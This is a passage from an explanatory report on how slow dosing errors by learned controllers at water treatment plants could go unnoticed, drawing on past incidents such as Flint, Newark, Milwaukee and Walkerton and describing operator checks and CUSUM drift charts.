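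Edwards objects that these people had known about their water for several months to a year and had been protecting themselves. Lead in blood has a half-life of roughly 30 days, so a rise of 8 µg/dL would fall to about 0.5 after four months without further exposure. A blood test can therefore miss past harm. In its *Important update* (2010), the CDC accepted part of the criticism and called the 2004 sentence misleading. Its reanalysis added thousands of missing tests from 2003. At addresses with lead service pipes, 6.0 per cent of results were 10 µg/dL or higher, compared with 2.0 per cent at other addresses.

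Guidotti and colleagues found less reason to blame the water. They screened 2,342 children under six in 2004 and found 65 with high blood lead, 46 of whom lived in homes without lead service pipes. Home inspections usually turned up another source, mostly old paint. Blood lead did not correlate with lead in the water in 107 children who had both measurements.

However, far more of the children lived in homes without lead pipes. Their figures work out at 5.3 per cent of children with lead pipes and about 2.3 per cent of the rest, which is close to the CDC's ratio. That difference could still come from paint, because houses where lead pipes remain tend to be old and unrenovated. Guidotti and colleagues warn that their study can't link individual children's blood lead to the water they drank, partly because many families were already using filters. WASA paid for the screening.

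Paint is a weaker objection to a comparison over time, because children's exposure to it didn't suddenly change in 2001. Edwards and colleagues made such a comparison in 2009. According to Science News' *Water-cleanup experiment caused lead poisoning*, the share of young children with blood lead above 10 µg/dL jumped from 0.5 per cent in the first half of 2001 to almost 5 per cent in the second half, and didn't return to its earlier level until about 2005. This timing matches that of the lead in the water, and is probably the best evidence that the treatment change harmed children.

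### Flint without a corrosion inhibitor

Until April 2014, Flint, Michigan, received Lake Huron water that Detroit had treated with orthophosphate, a protective chemical. The city then switched to the Flint River to save money while it waited for new infrastructure, and treated the water at its own old plant without orthophosphate. *Getting Serious about Useful Chemistry Learning* recounts that Flint's water administrator warned that the plant wasn't ready.

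Residents soon complained about the water's smell and taste, but they could not taste the lead, and tests of the water leaving the plant would not have detected it either. *A Case Study of Environmental Injustice* puts the exposure at about 20 months and notes that families could not have known of it without blood tests.

Researchers from Virginia Tech sampled household taps in August 2015, 16 months after the switch, and found a 90th percentile lead level of 26.8 µg/L. The city went back to lake water with orthophosphate on 16 October 2015 and began adding extra phosphate on 9 December. By August 2017 the 90th percentile had fallen to 7.9 µg/L, according to *Tracking reduction of water lead levels in two homes*.

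The pipes kept shedding lead long after the treatment was corrected. EPA sampling found that particulate lead averaged 37 µg/L in early 2016 and 9 µg/L that November. Most of these particles probably came from scale that had broken loose. A few homes still had severe problems, so a good city-wide figure did not mean every household was safe.

Leaving out the inhibitor may also have affected disinfection, because corroding iron pipes use up chlorine. *Interactive Effects of Copper Pipe, Stagnation, Corrosion Control, and Disinfectant Residual* describes laboratory simulations of Flint's water in which an iron wire represented the old mains. In these simulations, corrosion control and the remaining disinfectant both influenced the size of the decline in *Legionella pneumophila*, the bacterium that causes most Legionnaires' disease.

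Flint's omission was much larger than a slow dosing error. A smaller error would have been harder to find, though it would presumably have released less lead.

### Newark's silicate treatment

Newark's problem developed more slowly. Water from the Wanaque plant, which supplies the east of the city, contains zinc orthophosphate. Water from the Pequannock plant, which supplies most of the rest, had received sodium silicate since the 1990s. Vice's *How Newark Got Lead in Its Water* reports that the city had been lowering the water's pH since 2012 to reduce by-products. By the formula above, going from a pH of 8.0 to 7.2 would cut trihalomethanes by about 15 per cent. (These pH values are only an illustration.)

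Lead began rising in the Pequannock area in 2015, and lead in the city's water exceeded the national standard in the first half of 2017. That July the city raised the silicate dose from 8–12 mg/L to 12–15 mg/L. Lead exceeded the standard again in each of the next three half-years.

In December 2017 the city proposed operating targets of pH above 7.2, alkalinity above 30 mg/L and silica above 6 mg/L for the Pequannock water. A plant could meet all three targets every day while lead kept rising at the tap. An automatic controller that held these values perfectly would have done no better, because meeting them no longer guaranteed protection from lead.

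In October 2018 the engineering firm CDM Smith concluded that silicate no longer worked with Newark's current water. The protective lining was coming off the pipes and carrying lead particles with it, according to EPA's *Questions and Answers for Newark Drinking Water* (2019). The usual advice to run the tap before drinking had also become less useful, because the flow could shake more particles loose.

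The reported 90th percentile was 18 µg/L in the first half of 2018 and 48 µg/L in the second. It reached 52 µg/L in the first half of 2019, according to Materials Performance's *Newark Revamps Corrosion Control Strategy for Water Service Lines* (2019). Some of the last increase may reflect wider sampling, because the number of samples grew from 246 to 356. The City of Newark (2019) says its engineers had expected a rise partly for that reason. Orthophosphate treatment of the Pequannock supply began on 7 May 2019, and NJDEP, the state's environmental regulator, has since confirmed that corrosion control there is working properly.

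Lead did not rise in Newark's eastern supply, which served the same city over the same years. That points to the treatment and the water as the cause, rather than ageing pipes. The comparison doesn't show how much of the damage came from the lower pH and how much from the silicate, because the two supplies differed in both source and treatment.

The first breach of the standard came about five years after the first pH reductions, and the city had no diagnosis for another 16 months. According to consultants quoted by EnviroPolitics, official samples don't always reflect true lead levels, and a problem may have developed "without Newark's knowledge". State records also showed high levels of haloacetic acids, another group of by-products, so the lower pH had evidently not solved that problem.

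### Meeting one target and damaging another

In both Washington and Newark, treatment changes meant to reduce by-products weakened the protection against lead. By-products did fall in Washington, and anyone judging the change by them alone would have called it a success. A treatment change can meet one target while worsening results on another that the utility rarely samples.

A change in coagulant can have the same result. Renner describes two poisoned children in North Carolina, one in Greenville and one in Durham, where the tap water contained more than 800 µg/L of lead. Both cities had switched their coagulant from alum, which contains sulphate, to ferric chloride. This raised the ratio of chloride to sulphate, and investigators concluded that the higher ratio had made the water corrode lead solder. Durham's water passed its official tests, perhaps partly because the utility removed the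 tap's aerator, a small screen that had collected lead particles, before sampling.

The exact cause is somewhat disputed. Miranda, Keating and colleagues (2007), in *Blood Lead and Water Treatment*, attribute the rise in both cities to treatment changes that accompanied a switch to chloramine. If Renner is right, a controller that adds more ferric chloride to clear muddy water makes the water more corrosive by adding chloride as well as by raising its acidity.

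Plants measure turbidity far more often than lead, which makes this worse. A controller that acts every five minutes could use about 105,000 turbidity readings a year, while Washington collected about 50 lead samples in its first year on chloramine. Software that learns from whatever data is plentiful would learn almost nothing about lead.

### How many people drink the water before anyone acts

A simple sum shows how much the sampling interval matters. Suppose that a dosing error affects 100,000 people and that a monthly sample would detect it. The error can begin at any point in the month, so the average wait for the next sample is 15 days. The laboratory takes 5 days and the utility 2 more to correct the dose:

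100,000 people × (15 + 5 + 2) days = 2.2 million person-days

With a half-yearly sample, the average wait is 91 days.

| Sampling interval | Average wait (days) | Total time (days) | Exposure (million person-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 15 | 22 | 2.2 |
| Half-yearly | 91 | 98 | 9.8 |
| Yearly | 182 | 189 | 18.9 |

Instant laboratory results would reduce the exposure by 23 per cent with monthly sampling but by only 5 per cent with half-yearly sampling, because most of the delay for rarely measured substances comes before anyone takes the sample.

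The sum assumes that the first sample after the error detects it. If each sample has only a probability p of doing so, the average exposure becomes

people × [interval × (1/p − ½) + laboratory time + time to act]

When p is one half, monthly sampling gives 5.2 million person-days and half-yearly sampling gives 28 million. A slow dosing error has a low p at first because the change in the water is still small. A day of slightly weak chlorine adds as much to the total as a day of high lead, so the total measures how many people drank the water and for how long, not how badly it harmed them.

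Washington's experience was on a similar scale. Adler (2004), in *Lead*, reports that the system served about 130,000 residences, of which an estimated 18 per cent, or roughly 23,400, had lead pipes. From mid-2001 to the end of January 2004, that comes to about 22 million home-days. Not all of these homes had high lead, but most housed more than one person.

### One faulty model at many plants

A manual dosing mistake usually affects one plant, but software can repeat a mistake at every plant that runs it. K-water alone lists 43 plants with its system. If a faulty update reached 40 plants that each served 100,000 people, and each plant found the fault separately through monthly samples, the exposure would total 88 million person-days.

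Sharing results between plants could greatly reduce the total. If the 40 plants sampled on unrelated dates, the first bad sample would come after less than a day on average. If the laboratory then took 5 days and correcting every plant took 2, the total would be about 31 million person-days. This works only if someone compares results across plants and realises that the bad ones have the same cause. If staff at one plant treat a bad result as a local problem, the other plants get no warning.

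The closest real example of a shared failure involves regulation, not software. To meet limits on disinfection by-products, many American utilities switched to chloramine, and lead levels rose in several places. Miranda, Kim and colleagues (2006), in *Changes in Blood Lead Levels Associated with Use of Chloramines*, studied 7,270 records from Wayne County, North Carolina, and linked the switch there to higher lead in children's blood. The harm from the same decision can range from serious to very slight depending on the town. The effect in Wayne County was smaller in newer housing, and EPA notes that not every system with lead plumbing should expect to exceed the lead standard after such a switch.

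Rivers and pipes differ from place to place, which would similarly limit the harm from a shared software fault. A model that ignores organic carbon does little damage where organic carbon hardly varies. Newark's use of different treatments for its two supplies also kept its problem to one part of the city. Both supplies have used orthophosphate since 2019. It works better than the silicate did, but a dosing mistake that reached both supplies could now affect the whole city.

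Local tuning also helps, because when each plant fits its model to its own records, an error in one plant's data stays at that plant. But tuning doesn't correct errors in the parts that all plants share, such as the reward formula, a unit conversion or a rule for discarding unusual readings. If the shared reward leaves out the finished water's pH, as in the earlier alkali example, every plant will make the same error.

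Staged updates offer stronger protection. A utility can install the new version at one plant first and wait for the results before going further. In the example, a fault that monthly samples detect would then cause an average of 2.2 million person-days of exposure instead of 88 million. But the trial would have to cover the longest wait for a sample, the laboratory analysis and the time to act, which together take 37 days for a monthly measurement and more than six months for a half-yearly one.

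A rise in lead could take even longer to appear. Newark had been lowering its water's pH for about three years before lead levels began to rise, so even a six-month trial might have ended with normal results. The choice of plant also matters, because a town with few lead pipes could run the faulty version indefinitely without any rise in lead.

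## Operators, alarms and manual tests as a safeguard

Laboratory results can take months to reveal a wrong dose, but plant staff may find one within days. They can test the water with equipment that the controller doesn't use, and they learn things that no sensor measures. Several well-documented incidents show how this safeguard can fail. In all of them, people and ordinary automatic equipment controlled the dosing, not AI.

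### What staff can check

A jar test finds the right dose for today's water without using the controller's model or its training data. In the earlier wildfire example, the water needed 36.6 mg/L of coagulant and the model recommended 30.6. A technician who tried 25, 30, 35 and 40 mg/L in jars of that water would probably get the best result at 35 or 40, without having to know what had changed. But a jar test can't show whether the pump is delivering the intended dose.

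A grab sample covers that gap because it comes from the treated water. On day 20 of the 60-day example, a hand test would have measured 0.8 mg/L of chlorine while the display showed 1.0. Staff can also take samples where there are no instruments, such as the far end of the pipes.

Chemical deliveries provide a cruder check that needs no chemical testing. The plant in that example initially uses 136 litres of hypochlorite a day, or about 4,080 litres a month. If the pump delivers 10 per cent less than its setting, after a month the tank will still hold about 400 litres that were recorded as used. Someone who reads the tank level would notice the excess, as would a tanker driver who couldn't unload the full order.

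The drifting analyser is harder to catch this way because the pump delivers less, so the tank and the records agree. But the plant uses 6,720 litres over the 60 days instead of 8,160, and that 18 per cent drop should stand out against the same two months of the previous year.

Customers at thousands of taps notice cloudiness, taste and smell, and their complaints are more useful for detecting some errors than others. People may complain of too much chlorine, but few will complain that their water tastes less of it than before.

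Operators also know about events that the software has no input for. The operator who signs for a new supplier's coagulant, for example, knows that the product has changed.

### Two weeks of cloudy water in Milwaukee

Milwaukee takes its water from Lake Michigan and treats it at a northern and a southern plant. In September 1992 both plants switched their coagulant from alum to polyaluminium chloride, because alum makes water more acidic and the city was worried about lead and copper dissolving from its pipes. The following spring brought a rapid thaw and record rain. The table summarises the investigators' account of what happened at the southern plant, published in the National Academies' *Lessons from Waterborne Disease Outbreaks*.

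| Date in 1993 | Highest turbidity of treated water (NTU) | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February–17 March | 0.25 or less | Normal operation |
| 18 March | 0.35 | First unusual reading |
| 23 March | At least 0.45 | Start of ten days at or above this level |
| 28 and 30 March | 1.7 | Turbidity peaks although staff have adjusted the coagulant dose |
| 2 April | Much improved by 1 April | Plant goes back to alum |
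| 5 April | 1.5 | Health department hears of widespread absence from work and school |
| 7 April | Not given | Laboratories report *Cryptosporidium* in patients, and the mayor tells residents to boil their water |

In the ten years to January 1993, the turbidity of the plant's treated water had never exceeded 0.4 NTU. The parasite *Cryptosporidium*, which ordinary chlorination doesn't kill, passed through the filters. Investigators later traced people who fell ill after spending less than 48 hours in the area. The dates of these short stays implied that the parasite was in the water from 24 March to 5 April, and that much of the exposure happened before the mayor's warning.

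An estimated 403,000 people fell ill. Investigators based this figure on a telephone survey in which 26 per cent of 1,663 people reported watery diarrhoea. They subtracted a normal rate of 0.5 per cent and applied the rest to the population of five counties. A reader's comment below *How the outbreak of disease changed the way we engineer water* (Haycock, 2025) quotes the water-safety specialists Steve and Elizabeth Hrudey as saying that there are valid reasons to question the estimate. Stored blood samples, however, showed that the share of children in southern Milwaukee with antibodies to the parasite rose from 7 to about 80 per cent, so infections without symptoms must have been common. The investigators attributed 69 deaths to the outbreak, mostly among people with AIDS.

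The plant had instruments that could have helped, but the original investigation, quoted by Haycock, found that the monitors for continuously measuring filtered turbidity were not running. Operators also couldn't use the streaming current detector to adjust the coagulant dose, because it was installed incorrectly. They measured turbidity every eight hours, the minimum frequency the authorities allowed. At that interval, a two-hour spike has a one in four chance of coinciding with a test.

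The staff also had little experience with the new coagulant and had never used it during a spring thaw. A learned controller would have had the same problem, because it would have had about six months of relevant records and none from spring. It could not have predicted the spikes from the turbidity of the lake water either, because the investigators found no correlation between the two.

Other manual tests wrongly suggested that the water was safe. Samples from both plants tested negative for coliform bacteria, the usual sign of contamination, and the water met every state and federal standard then in force. *A massive outbreak in Milwaukee of cryptosporidium infection* (1994), by Mac Kenzie and colleagues, concludes that those standards were inadequate to detect the outbreak.

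Mac Kenzie, who led the fieldwork, recalled in Infectious Disease News' *Cryptosporidium in Milwaukees water supply caused widespread illness* (2012) that waterworks officials treated turbidity as a matter of appearance and were slow to share their data. This is only his account, but a sharp rise in customers' complaints also went unused. Foldy notes in *Linking Better Surveillance to Better Outcomes* that different agencies held the data on turbidity, complaints and absences. Together they might have given an earlier warning. Foldy worked for the city's health department, which afterwards set up a joint group with other agencies to interpret such information.

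Milwaukee's failure developed over days, far faster than a slow dosing error. The plant's readings were extreme compared with its history, yet no one warned the public for two weeks. A smaller change in the readings would have been much easier to overlook.

Turbidity can also look normal throughout an outbreak. *Surveillance for Waterborne-Disease Outbreaks* (Kramer, Herwaldt and colleagues) describes one in the Las Vegas area that lasted about seven months. Treated water had averaged below 0.1 NTU in the years before the outbreak, and turbidity did not rise markedly during it. Nobody linked the outbreak to drinking water until it was over. Its cause remains unclear, so it isn't evidence of a dosing error, but a turbidity chart would have given operators no reason to act.

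### Sudden overdoses at North Pine and Lowermoor

The incident at North Pine, a water treatment plant in Queensland, Australia, began when staff disabled an erratic flow switch and a high-fluoride alarm in April 2009. A flow switch detects whether water is moving, and plants commonly use one to stop dosing when it isn't. On 27 April the plant shut down, but nobody turned off the fluoride equipment. When almost no water is flowing, a normal feed rate produces a very high dose.

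Two days later a fluoride analyser went off its scale and triggered another alarm. Staff assumed the alarm was false because the plant wasn't running. About 400 households received water with around 13 times the maximum recommended dose, according to ProcessOnline's *Faulty flow switch and ignored alarm contribute to fluoride overdose* (2009). The official report, by Mark Pascoe of the International Water Centre, attributed the overdose to both mechanical and human error. The state's natural resources minister said that the report had found a failure of management by the operator, SEQwater, and that SEQwater had breached two laws.

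The Lowermoor incident in Cornwall, England, was just as sudden. On 6 July 1988 a relief driver delivered 20 tonnes of aluminium sulphate, a coagulant, to the unstaffed plant. He put it into a chlorine contact tank, just upstream of the treated-water reservoir, instead of the coagulant storage tank. The tanks had no labels, and one key opened every lock on the site. The acidic water that reached homes dissolved lead and copper from their pipes. Residents complained of sore throats, vomiting and short-term memory loss, while the water authority told them the water was safe.

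*Public Water Supply Contamination* (Marsh, 2023), a summary for a chemical engineers' incident database, lists inadequate monitoring of both the plant and the treated water among the root causes of the incident. It also notes that the water authority took nearly 16 days to tell the public health authority how serious the incident was. Comparing deliveries with stock could have helped, because the level in the storage tank would not have risen after a 20-tonne delivery.

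At both plants, staff had a harmless explanation. At North Pine, it was that a plant at a standstill couldn't be overdosing anyone. At Lowermoor, Marsh says an unreliable lime pump masked the problem, presumably because lime raises the pH and a faulty pump would account for acidic water. Slow dosing errors are even easier to explain away, since a small change in the dose can nearly always be blamed on the season.

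A routine test can catch a sudden error that no alarm has caught, but only when the next test is due. In Longburn, New Zealand, a contractor made an unauthorised change to the fluoride equipment on 29 March 2018. According to Scoop's *Fluoride levels in Longburn water supply* (2018), routine monitoring found the fault on 3 April. By then the error had lasted five days, even though it was large enough for laboratory tests to measure fluoride at 8.7 mg/L, against a target of 0.7 to 1.0 mg/L.

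### Tests that staff never did

Manual tests protect people only if someone does them. In Walkerton, Ontario, in May 2000, heavy rain washed manure from a farm into one of the town's wells. The organic matter used up the fixed dose of chlorine, leaving none to kill the bacteria. Operators logged a chlorine residual of 0.75 mg/L for 13, 14 and 15 May, but a public inquiry concluded that nobody had measured it. They habitually entered 0.5 or 0.75 every day of the month.

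A real test takes a few minutes and would almost certainly have revealed the problem on the first day. Instead, the laboratory reported contaminated samples to the utility's manager on 17 May, and two days later he told health officials that everything was okay. The health authority issued a boil-water notice on 21 May without having seen the results. According to the National Academies volume, seven people died and about 2,300 became ill in a town of some 4,800.

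Wellington, New Zealand, had a much slower failure. The NZ Herald reported that a review found the region's water hadn't been properly fluoridated for at least six years, partly because regulators had checked only that the utility never added too much. The utility had also switched off fluoride at two plants without telling its board or the public. RNZ's *Scathing review finds fluoridation not a priority for Wellington Water* reports that eight months passed after the first shutdown before a team was formed to deal with it. Many people there knew that something needed to be done, but it was unclear who should do it.

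The case shows that underdosing can continue for years under human control when the rules, and therefore the checks, cover only overdosing. Staff might have acted faster if chlorine had been low, because low chlorine is more dangerous than low fluoride.

### What the AI incident databases can show

Two public collections might include a report of a dosing failure caused by a learned controller. One is the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that had more than 1,200 entries by October 2025. The other is the AI Incidents Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

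Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied more than 200 incidents from the first collection and then tested her categories on a random sample of 200. Her examples of AI failures and failed human oversight come from settings such as courts, health care, immigration, policing and driving, and none concerns water treatment. But she wasn't looking for dosing failures, so the database may still contain some.

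Finding no cases in a complete search of both collections would still be weak evidence that learned controllers dose safely. Hoffmann points out that the AI Incident Database depends on journalism and favours events that attract attention. It also misses harm that doesn't occur as a distinct event. The OECD's monitor draws on news reports too. For a slow dosing error to appear in either, someone would have to discover it, trace it to the software and tell a reporter. Coverage can also come late, as with Washington's lead problem, which took 39 months to reach a newspaper.

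### Why people accept a machine's answer

Hoffmann's examples are more useful as evidence of how people supervise software. Automation bias is the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective and accurate than it is, and anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees.

Both probably contributed to a failure in the United Kingdom, where immigrants had to pass an English test. The testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for someone else, and two staff members had to agree before a result became invalid. The software flagged 97 per cent of recordings over three years. A tool that flags nearly everyone gives almost no information about any one person, but the reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and the rest questionable. The government cancelled visas based on these results.

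Having two reviewers for each case did not protect against the bias because each case looked plausible by itself. Hoffmann notes that such biases are hard to detect in single decisions but become apparent across a large set. An operator who approves doses one at a time would have the same problem, since each dose might be only slightly lower than the last even when the month's average is clearly too low.

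The more autonomous dosing systems resemble partly automated driving, in which the car drives itself while the driver watches, ready to take over. People are bad at watching passively for long periods, and the US road-safety regulator found many crashes in which the software had handed back control less than a second before impact. An operator would usually have hours to respond to a wrong dose, but might have watched the screen for months without needing to intervene, which is poor preparation for noticing a small change.

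Incentives can also discourage people from overruling software. NarxCare, an American tool, gives patients a risk score for misuse of opioid drugs. Its maker says the score should only inform doctors' decisions, but many doctors follow it closely because they fear losing their licences, and some patients in severe pain have had difficulty getting medicine. At a waterworks, managers can see the chemical bill rise when an operator sets a dose above the software's recommendation, but they may not see the benefit.

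Research on remedies has given mixed results. Hoffmann reports that explaining the software's reasoning has made these biases worse in some cases. People who know little about AI rely on it more, but those who know a lot can distrust it so much that their decisions become less accurate.

The evidence is mostly case histories, and none of it comes from a control room. It is enough to make it plausible that operators would accept a slightly wrong dose, but not to estimate how often they would. Estimating that would take an experiment in which trained operators supervised a simulated plant with a small, growing dosing error.

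### Alarms that staff learn to ignore

The staff at North Pine wrongly assumed that the alarm was false, but that assumption is often correct. Suppose that an alarm sounds falsely once a month and that a real overdose happens once in five years. In five years, staff will hear 60 false alarms and one real one, so each alarm has about a 1.6 per cent chance of being real. Halving the number of false alarms raises that chance to only about 3 per cent.

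It therefore makes more sense for staff to take a grab sample after every alarm than to judge whether the alarm seems real. If each sample takes 20 minutes, the 61 alarms will require about 20 hours of work over five years, which is very little compared with the consequences of an overdose.

Requiring operators to take a sample after every alarm stops working when there are too many alarms. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one control room supervises ten plants with 200 alarms each, and that each alarm goes off falsely once every 100 days. The control room would get 20 false alarms a day, and sampling after each would take nearly seven hours in total. If each alarm went off falsely every 10 days, there would be a false alarm about every seven minutes, and no team could follow them all up. Statistical alarms for slow drift would add to this load, so they need a low rate of false alarms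 too.

Staff may also be tempted to switch off nuisance alarms, as happened with the erratic flow switch at North Pine. Disabling a faulty device for an afternoon may be reasonable, but staff may then forget about it and leave it disabled. A plant can guard against this by setting a time limit whenever an alarm is disabled and naming someone to do manual checks until the repair is finished.

### Reviewing a controller that acts every few minutes

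Requiring an operator to approve every dose that an automatic controller sets would take too much staff time. If K-water's models for eight processes each produced a setting every five minutes, operators would have 2,304 settings to approve a day. At 30 seconds each, this would take 19 hours. If the models ran every minute, approving a day's settings would take 96 hours, or the full working day of 12 people.

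Having a person approve each adjustment would also miss the error. If a dose drifts down by 1 per cent a week, each five-minute adjustment lowers it by only 0.0005 per cent on average. No reviewer could object to a change that small. But the approvals would leave a record of human consent to every step, which could make the final dose look better checked than it was.

Reviewers can catch the drift by looking at the total change instead. In the 60-day example, the chlorine dose falls by 0.01 mg/L a day from 1.7 mg/L. It is down by 4 per cent after one week, which could be ordinary variation, and by 16 per cent after four weeks. An operator who compares each week's average dose with the average a month earlier, allowing for flow, would have a clear reason to take a grab sample.

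A dose that was wrong from the first day shows no trend, so the plant still needs periodic jar tests and grab samples. Limits on the dose guard against large changes that the software makes between reviews. Together these measures take perhaps an hour or two of an operator's day, and they direct attention to things that a person can judge.

### Keeping manual checks honest

A jar test is much less useful if the technician already knows what the software recommends. Choosing the best jar takes some judgement, so someone who has seen a recommendation of 20 mg/L may well pick a jar near 20. In a blind comparison, the technician writes down a dose before seeing the software's.

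One comparison proves little because people and jar tests both vary. If the difference between the two doses scatters by 10 per cent from test to test, the average of n comparisons is uncertain by about

10 ÷ √n per cent

so 16 comparisons reduce the uncertainty to 2.5 per cent. A controller that underdoses by 5 per cent would then stand out fairly clearly, after 16 days of daily tests or nearly four months of weekly ones. If technicians saw the software's dose first and moved their own answers halfway towards it, the average difference would shrink to 2.5 per cent. A plant that investigated only differences above 4 per cent would miss the error.

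If the AI's dose and the operators' dose keep differing, either could be wrong, since the operators may be the ones adding too much. Staff can find out which by treating water at both doses, in jars or a pilot plant, and measuring everything that matters, including organic carbon and pH as well as turbidity.

Staff also need practice at setting doses themselves. Milwaukee's operators struggled with a coagulant they had used for only six months, and operators who rarely set a dose could be equally unprepared when the software fails. Scheduled manual shifts help, but they give each team little practice. If five teams share one manual shift a month, each team gets only two or three a year, probably in calm weather. Simulator exercises can add practice with storms and floods. Keeping the guardrails active and sampling more often would limit the risk from mistakes during manual shifts.

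Manual shifts also supply some of the varied doses that retraining needs, provided that the plant labels them and includes them in the data.

Finally, someone has to check the operators' manual tests. A very simple inspection would have exposed Walkerton's log, because real chlorine measurements don't alternate between two round numbers for months. A supervisor can also include an occasional sample of known concentration among the routine ones, without telling the person who tests it. Results should also go directly to someone outside the plant. Walkerton's laboratory reported its findings only to the manager, and health officials spent the next few days looking for a source in food.

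## Statistical methods for detecting slow drift

Grab samples and blind jar tests produce a series of small differences, and staff need a rule for deciding when those differences indicate a fault. Staff can track the difference between two independent estimates of the same quantity, such as the analyser's reading minus the result of a hand test. Charting the chlorine reading alone would not help, because the controller holds it at the setpoint whatever the analyser's bias. Statisticians developed good methods for detecting drift in these differences in the 1950s, and the calculations fit on a small spreadsheet. Newer machine-learning detectors can compare many sensors at once, but a common scoring method greatly overstates how well some of them perform.

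### What to compare

| Comparison | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Analyser and grab sample | Analyser drift | An error in the hand test that staff also used to calibrate the analyser |
| Two analysers of different types | Drift in either one | An error that both took from the same calibration |
| Metered chemical feed and fall in the tank level | A faulty pump or feed meter | A wrong dose that the pump delivers accurately |
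| Measured residual and residual predicted by a model | Analyser drift or weakened chemical | An error already present in the model's training data |

Two accurate measurements still differ at random. If the analyser's random error has a standard deviation of 0.06 mg/L and the hand test's is 0.08 mg/L, and the two errors are unrelated, the difference between the measurements has a standard deviation of √(0.06² + 0.08²), or 0.1 mg/L. Below, σ (sigma) stands for the standard deviation of this difference.

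Detecting drift from the volume in the chemical tank takes less statistical work, because the discrepancy accumulates there. With the 10 per cent pump fault described earlier, the excess in the tank grows by 13.6 litres a day, so staff who can judge the volume to within 60 litres could detect the fault on the fifth day.

A model of chlorine demand, as described earlier, can replace the hand test in this comparison, but its errors are usually larger and tend to last for days because rivers change slowly.

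Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, proves that a single instrument can't be enough. The proof starts from

reading = true value + bias + noise

An instrument's readings can rise by 0.01 mg/L a day because the true value is rising or because the instrument's bias is. No calculation on those readings alone can separate the two cases, unless the rise is faster than the real quantity could change. A second instrument that measures how fast the true value is changing makes it possible to separate them. The software adds up the second instrument's readings over time and subtracts the total from the first instrument's reading. The remainder stays level if only the true value rose, but grows in proportion to the time t if the bias rose. The accumulated noise grows only with √t, so the drift eventually exceeds it.

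Klymenko also tested this on simulated data from a tank and a heated vessel. With one instrument, the software correctly classified only 2 of the 207 sensor drifts it detected, and misclassified 176 as real changes in the process. With a second instrument, it classified 198 of 213 correctly. The same person designed the method and the test, and each simulated drift built up over only a few minutes, so these rates may not hold at a waterworks. The proof doesn't depend on the timescale, though. For chlorine, a grab sample can replace the second instrument and is more direct, since it measures the true value itself.

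### Fixed limits and cumulative sums

The simplest chart, called a Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when one difference is more than 3σ from its normal value, which in this example means more than 0.3 mg/L. It tests each point separately, so twenty differences of 0.1 mg/L in a row would not raise an alarm.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds the small differences up. The first step is to express each difference in units of σ:

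z(t) = (difference on day t − normal difference) ÷ σ

The running total is then

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

and the chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting k each time drains the total when the differences are only noise. The maximum with zero stops the total from going negative, which would give a later drift a deficit to make up first. A second total, calculated with −z in place of z, watches for errors in the other direction. Common choices are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

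Statisticians compare charts by average run length, the average number of samples until an alarm. It should be long when nothing is wrong and short when something is. On the fixed chart, noise alone exceeds 3σ in either direction 0.27 per cent of the time, so a false alarm occurs on average every 370 samples (1 ÷ 0.0027). A lasting bias of 1σ brings one of the limits to within 2σ of the new average, so each sample has a 2.28 per cent chance of crossing it and an alarm takes 44 samples on average. With the same bias, CUSUM gains about 0.5 per sample (1 − 0.5) and takes about ten samples to pass its alarm threshold of 5.

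The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* confirms these figures:

| Lasting bias | Fixed 3σ chart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives the newest sample a fixed weight, here 0.2, and the previous average the rest. It performs much like CUSUM. Both detect a 1σ bias about four times as fast as the fixed chart and raise fewer false alarms. With one sample a day, CUSUM would raise a false alarm about every 15 months, compared with once a year for the fixed chart. The fixed chart is slightly faster for a bias of 3σ or more, so many factories run it alongside CUSUM.

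The analyser in the earlier example passes every accuracy check while reading 0.12 mg/L too high, a bias of 1.2σ. CUSUM would detect this bias in fewer than ten samples on average, provided the plant sets the normal difference to zero. If the bias was already present when staff set up the chart, and they used the average difference at that time as normal, CUSUM would never detect it.

Any chart takes a long time to detect a very small bias. For a bias of a quarter of σ, or 0.025 mg/L here, JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance* gives an average of 281 samples before detection for the fixed chart and 139 for CUSUM.

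The plant chooses the constants k and h. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, k should be half the bias that the plant most wants to catch. No chart with the same false-alarm rate detects a bias of exactly that size faster. Raising the threshold h makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. By a standard approximation, raising h from 5 to 8 extends the time between false alarms from 465 samples to about 9,500, while the delay in detecting a 1σ bias grows only from 10 samples to 16. Because false alarms add up across charts, a plant with twenty charts, each taking one sample a day, would have a false alarm every 23 days with h at 5 and about every 16 months with h at 8.

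Just after repairing an analyser, staff can restart S at half of h instead of zero, which makes the chart more sensitive in case the repair didn't work. This cuts the average delay for a 1σ bias from 10.4 samples to 6.35, while the time between false alarms shortens only from 465 samples to 430.

All these figures assume that each sample's error is unrelated to the one before. Online readings taken a minute apart break this assumption, since whatever disturbs one reading usually disturbs the next. Even if the errors were unrelated, a chart that averages 465 samples between false alarms would raise one about every eight hours with a reading every minute. Daily averages are therefore better than minute-by-minute readings for detecting slow drift.

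### A drift of 0.01 mg/L a day

In the 60-day example the analyser's bias grows by 0.01 mg/L a day. Suppose that staff take one grab sample a day and that σ is 0.1 mg/L. Ignoring noise, the difference between analyser and grab sample develops as follows:

| Day | Difference (mg/L) | z | CUSUM total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 5.5 (alarm) |
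| 30 | 0.30 | 3.0 | Fixed chart reaches its limit |

CUSUM raises its alarm on day 15, when the true residual is 0.85 mg/L, and the fixed chart does so on day 30, when the residual is 0.70 mg/L.

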